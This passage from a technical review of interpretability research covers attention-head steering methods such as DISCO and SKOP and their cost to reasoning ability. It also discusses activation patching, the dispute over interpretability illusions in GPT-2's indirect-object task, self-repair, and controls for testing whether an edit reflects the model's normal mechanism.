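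The result for values and outputs still holds with softmax, at least for what the edited layer writes, because changing W_V or W_O doesn't change that layer's attention weights. Later layers can still turn a shift along one line into something more complicated. Edits to queries and keys are more restricted because softmax keeps the head's output a weighted average of the values already in the context, as *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out. If those values all lie on one line, redirecting attention cannot move the output off it. Softmax also makes rank a less reliable guide to which attention patterns are possible. According to *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026), when softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, low-rank scores can approximate attention patterns that would otherwise require a higher rank.

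The experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* agree with its proofs. Value and output updates produced shifts of exactly rank one, but the algebra almost guarantees this, so the result barely tests the proofs. The query and key results are more informative. Those updates produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all the attention matrices could change, the query and key updates made a real contribution, but their effect didn't simply add to that of the value and output updates.

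Independent evidence from full-size language models is less direct. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal through the residual stream in three instruction-tuned models. Steering lost about 9% of its effect when they held all attention scores fixed, and 64% when they held the values fixed. This fits the theory that a fixed vector acts like a change to values and outputs. However, the result covers only refusal, and DISCO's results for corrigibility show that steering queries alone can be powerful.

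### How steering draws attention away from needed tokens

The 3% limit in the DISCO experiments applied to grammar and coherence, but a model can write fluently and still have lost much of its ability to reason. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured that loss in *Don't Lose Focus*.

In one test problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. Llama 3.1 8B normally answers $18, but with a power-seeking vector added to its queries, it replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, this steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. The model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11 answers, so this mistake can explain at most half of the 22 additional errors.

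Luo and colleagues trace the damage to how query steering changes attention ratios. For each head, they define the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set contained fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers added the power-seeking vector while the model processed ordinary maths, reasoning and reading tasks. The focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention to the remaining tokens (the "tail") in 31% of cases, where a case is one head at one step of the text. They lost at least 25 points in 10% of cases.

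Query steering works by changing attention. Removing from the steering vector every direction along which the keys vary would prevent any such change, so this remedy would also prevent the steering. When Luo and colleagues removed directions that held only 20% of the variance in the keys, they eliminated most of the steering effect.

Their own method, SKOP, blocks only the movement from focus tokens to the tail:

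1. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and find each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. They take the difference k_a − k_b between the keys of a focus token a and a tail token b, and average (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ over many such pairs to get a matrix S.
3. They keep the strongest eigenvectors of S, enough to hold 90% of its total. Steering along these directions changes the gap between focus and tail scores the most.
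4. They remove those directions from the steering vector r.
5. They do this only in the 20% of heads where rᵀSr/‖r‖² is largest, and use the original vector in the rest.

The average squared change in the score gap is (α²/d) rᵀSr, so step 4 removes the parts of r that contribute most to it. The eigenvectors of S are the singular vectors of the matrix of all the key differences. Like SEKA's directions, they are computed from recorded keys, not from the weights.

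With SKOP, the share of cases where focus tokens lost at least 10 points fell from 31% to 10%, and the share with a 25-point loss fell from 10% to 1%. The table compares methods on Llama. Its first column averages the ratings for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, and its third averages four tests of ability: instruction-following, science questions, common sense and GSM8K.

| Method | Three behaviours | TruthfulQA | Four ability tests | GSM8K |
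|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Head outputs | 2.44 | 66.8 | 26.4 | 20.6 |
| Head outputs, adapted to each input (SADI) | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 58.6 |
| Attention input | 2.72 | 81.6 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Queries (DISCO) | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| Queries with SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

Ordinary query steering lowered Llama's average score on the ability tests by more than half. SKOP reduced the loss to 7% and kept almost all of the steering effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the loss with SKOP was larger, at 12%, but far below the 56% for ordinary query steering.

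The other methods probably look worse here than they would in normal use. Luo and colleagues steered every layer (and every head, for methods that act on heads) and chose the strength with the best steering score, regardless of its effect on ability, whereas Torop and colleagues selected heads or layers on validation data. The comparison between queries with and without SKOP is fairer because both steer all the heads. SKOP also did better throughout a sweep over steering strengths. Without it, ability fell almost to zero at the highest strengths for wealth-seeking and corrigibility.

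SKOP also isn't the best choice if only truthfulness matters. The strongest methods on TruthfulQA scored 10 to 16 points higher than SKOP, and one of them, SADI, lost less ability than the others.

### Which part of the vector does the damage

A projection shortens the steering vector, so SKOP might preserve ability just by steering less. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the selected heads to the length they would have after the projection, without changing their direction. The shortened vectors scored about the same as SKOP on TruthfulQA (64.5 and 64.1), but their average accuracy on the common-sense test and GSM8K was 36.4, compared with 62.6 for SKOP. Tiwari and colleagues' comparison did not control for size in this way.

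They also split each vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and used each part separately to steer only the selected heads. The last column gives the share of cases in which focus tokens lost at least 10 points of attention.

| Vector used in the selected heads | TruthfulQA | Common sense and GSM8K | Large loss of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
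| Part SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss of ability. The part it removes produced little of the gain and most of the loss. When lengthened, the removed part recovered much of the gain, but it then caused a greater loss of ability than the full vector did.

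Much of the harm to ability may come from very few directions. In Gemma, Luo and colleagues varied how many directions they removed from each selected head. Removing 2 gave an average ability score of 43.6 and a power-seeking rating of 2.49. Removing 44, the usual setting, gave 50.0 and 2.25, and removing 180 gave 50.6 and 2.09. Most of the protection came from the first few directions, and removing more mainly weakened the steering. Exactly how much ability the first two recovered is unclear, because the paper gives two results for unprojected steering, one with a power-seeking rating of 1.93 and an average ability score of 24.8, and the other with 2.61 and 12.6.

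These tests are good evidence that drawing attention away from focus tokens causes much of the damage in query steering, but weaker evidence about other kinds of steering. Adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change that head's attention, yet in Llama it reduced the model's abilities about as much as query steering did. It could still disturb attention in later layers, but it could also do harm in other ways, and Luo and colleagues limit their claim to queries. They suspect that SKOP still steers mainly by moving attention among the focus tokens, but they haven't tested this directly.

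### Longer prompts

Query steering should do more harm as prompts get longer, because the small attention weights on irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose the relevant token's score is 12 above that of every other token. With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token gets 99.4% of the attention, and a steering vector that reduces the gap to 10 lowers this to 95.7%. With 16,000 other tokens, the same reduction lowers the token's share from 91% to 58%.

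Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a retrieval test. They hid a fact in filler text of increasing length, asked Llama to find it, and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. The unsteered model found the fact 100% of the time in prompts of 1,000 tokens and 97.8% at 16,000. With ordinary query steering, retrieval fell from 99.5% to 72.6%. The steering also weakened, with the share of answers in quotation marks dropping from 88.5% to 36.4%.

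SKOP did better on both measures at 16,000 tokens, where the model found the fact 88.2% of the time and used quotation marks in 71.6% of its answers. Retrieval accuracy still fell by almost ten percentage points, and at 1,000 tokens the model used quotation marks slightly less often with SKOP than with ordinary steering. The experiment covers one model, one simple kind of retrieval and a formatting instruction, so it doesn't show that SKOP would preserve retrieval from long documents while steering something like truthfulness.

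### Singular directions of the weights

As of October 2026, no published work seems to steer truthfulness, tone or a similar behaviour in a language model by rescaling a few singular directions of its QK or OV matrices. The closest evidence comes from related methods. For example, Tiwari and colleagues modestly reduced invented objects in captions, and AntiPaSTO trains changes to whole-layer matrices.

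Other recent methods edit small parts of a model without using its singular directions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn a steering vector into rank-one edits to the weights of selected components. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers single coordinates of an activation, each tied to one slice of a weight matrix.

DISCO's vectors could be used to test directly whether a few singular directions are enough to change a behaviour. Multiplying a value vector by W_O gives a mixture of the output directions v of that head's OV matrix, except in unusual cases where W_V has lost rank. One could keep only the few largest terms and check whether the behaviour still changes.

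Even if one term per head were enough, many heads might be needed. Luo and colleagues compared steering different groups of Llama's 1,024 heads with the original query vectors. Steering the 20% of heads that SKOP selects raised the TruthfulQA score by 8.4 points, steering the other 80% raised it by 12.1, and steering all of them raised it by 19.5. So about 200 directions, chosen from heads where steering has an unusually strong effect, produced less than half of the full change, whereas the pronoun flip in GPT-2 Small probably needed about four directions.

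## Testing whether a flip shows what it seems to show

A flipped answer is weak evidence of how the model made its original choice, because a strong enough edit can force almost any answer, and an edit can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. An edit can also seem to fail because later heads compensate for it. It makes sense to check first whether the edit uses the model's normal route, because we learn little about the model from running controls on an effect that the edit itself created.

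### Patching and two ways to score it

Most of these checks use activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation of some part of it, and pastes that activation into a run on another prompt. If the model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", using an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that part probably carries information about the landmark. A patch can also be limited to one direction v of length one:

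patched activation = x + ((x′ − x)·v)v

Here x is the original activation and x′ is the one from the other prompt. The component of x perpendicular to v stays the same. The unamplified pronoun swap is a patch of this kind, except that it uses an average activation instead of one from a particular prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored patches on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in two ways. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, aiming to make the model predict the repeated name. The fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD, is the average over prompts of

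1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.7, the FLDD is 80%, but the model still predicts the right name, so the patch does not raise interchange accuracy. At an FLDD of 100%, the two names have equal logits. The unamplified pronoun swap has an FLDD of 143% on "he" prompts and 64% on "she" prompts, computed from the average logit differences.

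A patch can have a high FLDD and change the model's behaviour very little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* to argue for interchange accuracy. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference, even if that patch alone never flips an answer. On this task, halving GPT-2's average logit difference cuts the odds on the right name to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect. FLDD is easiest to interpret when the paper also gives the original logit difference.

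### How a patch can open an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Because h₂ is always zero, the output comes entirely from h₃ and equals x. The number h₁ is causally disconnected, since it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The number h₂ is dormant, since changing it would change the output but the network never does so on its own.

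Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and we patch from a run with input 5, where h = (5, 0, 5).

- Patching h₁ gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Patching h₂ gives (1, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5.
- Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output also becomes 5.

The patch along v works because the difference between the runs, (4, 0, 4), has a component of 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The variation in h₁, which normally has no effect, now activates h₂. Judged by the output alone, v explains the network as well as h₃ does, even though the network never uses h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

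The patched activation along v is 5/√2, the same as in the run with input 5. But no input produces the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is zero for every input. Keeping the activation along the edited direction within its normal range therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole activation is normal.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space are causally disconnected from its output.

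They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. For comparison, they used a gradient to compute a third, the direction in the residual stream that most quickly shifts the name mover heads' attention scores from one name to the other.

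They then split each direction into a part that later weights act on and a part that those weights map to zero, and patched along each part separately. The later weights were the output matrix for the MLP and the query matrices of the three name mover heads for the residual stream. Each cell gives the FLDD, then interchange accuracy.

| Direction | Whole activation | Direction | Part read later | Part ignored |
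|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained | −8% / 0% | 46.7% / 4.2% | 13.5% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |
| Residual stream, trained | 123.6% / 54.8% | 140.7% / 74.8% | 127.5% / 63.1% | 13.9% / 0.4% |
| Residual stream, gradient | 123.6% / 54.8% | 111.5% / 45.1% | 106.5% / 40.6% | 2.2% / 0% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. When one direction has a large effect but the component that contains it has none, the patch has probably activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The two residual-stream directions kept over 90% of their FLDD without the ignored part. They also have a cosine similarity of 0.78, even though one came from training on answers and the other from attention scores, which is good evidence that both describe something the model uses.

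In another test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, which had a stronger effect than the original. The search could therefore produce the effect without relying on anything the MLP had learned.

The real MLP may still contain two directions that carry the names' order and cancel each other, and the patch may disturb only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two communicating heads.

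### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Activations normally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have an ignored part. They apply the test to h₃, the hidden unit in the small network that everyone agrees carries the signal. The output depends on the hidden vector only through its component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to fail the test.

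That failure occurs only if we leave the vector short. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. (This calculation doesn't support the claim, in a footnote by Wu and colleagues, that rescaling would make the loss larger.) The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test, because the part of it that affects the output also points along (0, 2, 1). The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network because the network has only one output number. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

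Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is more convincing. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, on a task the model got right 91.6% of the time. They take this as a failure to find any structure, and compare it with accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. They also criticise an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer.

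The two groups agree on more than their dispute suggests. In their own run, Wu and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 but 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title.

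### Can singular directions mislead in this way?

The SVD gives some protection against disconnected components. If a singular value isn't zero, its input vector u is perpendicular to every vector the matrix maps to zero, so no part of u is disconnected from that matrix. But later heads may read only part of the output vector v, and two singular directions can cancel each other.

For example, suppose a head writes 3 along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and 4 along v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) on one prompt, which add up to (5, 0). On another prompt it writes −3 and −4, which gives (−5, 0). If later heads read only the second coordinate, they receive zero from this head on both prompts. Patching v₁ alone from the second prompt into the first gives (1.4, −4.8), so the later heads receive a strong signal. Patching the whole head gives (−5, 0), so they still receive zero. Patches of singular directions are therefore also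 worth comparing with a whole-head patch.

Merullo and colleagues addressed the illusion by patching the singular directions through which the S-inhibition heads signal to the mover head. This gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. Their baseline, a patch of the whole layer-8 MLP, which nobody expected to carry the signal, gave −8% and 0%. They also compared against a directly optimised vector, the gradient of the attention scores, which gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained on answers reached 140.7% and 74.8%. The singular directions therefore almost cancel the model's preference on average but flip fewer than half as many answers as the best single direction, which is still a good result for directions chosen mainly from the weights.

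An edit can have a large effect even if it acts through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The whole-head replacements by Wang and colleagues are better evidence. Inverting the signal of all four heads gave an FLDD of about 189%. The whole heads have a larger effect than the directions inside them, which is the opposite of the pattern in the MLP.

Wu and colleagues' results for single heads limit what we can conclude from one direction. They trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, and none of these directions flipped any answers. With heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, interchange accuracy stayed below 20%. Merullo and colleagues could switch the mover head's attention using only chosen multiples of one direction of head 8.10, but the signal that normally decides the answer seems to come from many heads.

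### Self-repair

A small effect can also mislead, because when an experimenter removes a component, later ones sometimes change their output to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and GPT-2's backup name movers do it on the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others that found the same kind of backup behaviour in large language models, where patching a whole component can make it look unimportant.

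To detect self-repair, we can measure the effect of an edit twice. The direct effect is the change in logit difference when every later component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when they are free to respond. The share repaired is

1 − total effect / direct effect

If removing a direction lowers the logit difference by 1.0 directly but by only 0.3 in total, later components have repaired 70% of the direct drop. Ranking by total effect alone would put this direction below one with a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair.

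The pronoun swap measures only direct effects, while the experiments that remove inhibition directions let later layers respond. We therefore can't determine which direction matters more by comparing effect sizes between the two studies.

Redundancy differs from self-repair because it doesn't require any other head to change its output. If four heads contribute equally to a signal, removing one leaves three quarters of it. Editing all four together exposes the redundancy, but backup heads may still compensate for the larger edit. Testing for that self-repair requires comparing the edit's direct and total effects.

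Layer normalisation can also hide an effect, even if later heads do not respond to the edit. Suppose a direction contributes 0.1 to a logit difference of 3.5, and removing it reduces the residual vector's scale by 2%. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining 3.4 becomes about 3.47. The logit difference falls by only 0.03, less than a third of the direction's contribution.

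Makelov and colleagues conjecture that backup heads may also explain why the trained residual-stream direction flipped more answers than the gradient. The gradient describes only what the three name mover heads read, while the trained direction can affect every later head.

### Controls

The usual first control is to edit along a random direction, which catches edits that would work in any direction. The random edit must change the activation by the same amount as the real one. Even then, a random direction is easy to beat. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so a random edit moves the activation only about 1/28 as far along the useful direction as an ideal edit would. If the direction was found by training, repeating the search with random weights is a harder test.

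Other directions of the same head are a closer comparison because they share its attention pattern. Editing them tests whether disturbing the head in any way would have been enough to flip the behaviour. Merullo and colleagues removed each direction of every inhibition head in turn, and the direction with the highest composition score usually had a clearly larger effect than the rest.

Keeping edits within the natural range rules out effects that appear only at strengths the model never produces, such as many of the amplified pronoun flips. As the small network shows, the experimenter should also check what later components receive. Makelov and colleagues did this by measuring the MLP's output along the gradient direction. The output barely differed between the two name orders before the patch, but differed strongly in the opposite direction afterwards.

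Overall similarity is a weaker check. When Franco and colleagues removed the signals that ACC++ had traced, the residual vectors kept almost the same length and had a cosine of about 0.99 with the originals. But two vectors of similar length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, which is about four times a vector's typical component along a random direction. The component along one direction could therefore be very unusual while the vector as a whole looks normal.

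Testing on new prompts reveals directions that depend on particular names or phrases. Makelov and colleagues used 216 names, 144 objects, 75 places and three templates, split equally between training and testing. They found that the illusion was strongest when the search overfitted a small dataset. The ACC++ traces showed that wording and name order can matter too. Franco and colleagues also traced the task in four languages. The models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. An edit that works in English may therefore fail on a translation of the same prompt.

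Testing an edited model on unrelated tasks shows what else the edit changed. Query steering, for example, damaged Llama's arithmetic. For a weight edit, the most useful tests are texts that strongly activate the edited direction. Merullo and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the inhibition heads attend to earlier items in lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and". Deleting the directions that carry these heads' signal might therefore make GPT-2 repeat list items, which two-name prompts would not reveal.

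### Does the model use the direction to choose?

A direction can pass all the controls and still play only a small part in the model's normal choice. If the model uses a direction to choose between two answers, the direction's activation should differ between the two kinds of prompt before any edit, and removing that difference should make the choice less reliable. One test is to set the activation to the same midpoint on every prompt. For L10.H9.SV0, one of the feminine directions in the pronoun task, the midpoint is 0.19.

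We can estimate the result from the published numbers. Leaving aside the constant shift in the edited runs, moving the activations halfway should lower the logit difference by about 1.35, half as much as the full swap. This would leave averages of about +1.2 on "he" prompts and +1.5 on "she" prompts, so GPT-2 would usually still prefer the right pronoun. The model could therefore often choose correctly without the information in these directions, which we couldn't have learned from a 100% flip rate.

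The same caution applies to changes in weights. ROME overwrites a fact with a rank-one change to an MLP's output matrix. Earlier work found that this can succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 with changes along a single direction. They scored success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. When they removed the part of the direction that the original output matrix maps to zero, every score fell below 0.001. So an edit can insert a new answer in a layer that played no role in producing the original one.

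Changing a singular value is more constrained because it only rescales a connection that the matrix already has, but it can still make a minor connection decisive. This matters if we want to explain the original answer or predict what the model will do on a new prompt. If we only want to control the output, an edit that works through an unusual route can still be useful.

The table compares the pronoun swap by Ahmad and colleagues, the name-inhibition experiments by Merullo and colleagues, and SEKA, the method Li and colleagues use to amplify the keys of marked text. A dash marks a check that matters less because the aim is to control the model, not to explain its normal behaviour.

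| Check | Pronoun swap | Name inhibition | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole component also has the effect | Not reported | Passed, in Wang and colleagues' tests | – |
| Effect survives later layers' response | Not tested; edit follows the last layer | Passed | Passed |
| Random directions do much less | Not reported | Passed | Failed in four of five models on CounterFact |
| Other directions of the same head do less | Not reported | Passed | – |
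| Works at natural strength | Partly; 38% flipped | Partly; 35% flipped | – |
| Works on new prompts or tasks | Unclear | Partly; also works on short lists | Passed, with uneven gains |
| Leaves unrelated tasks intact | Not reported | Not reported | No change unless text is marked |
| Removing the information weakens the choice | Indirect support from learned masks | Passed for attention | – |
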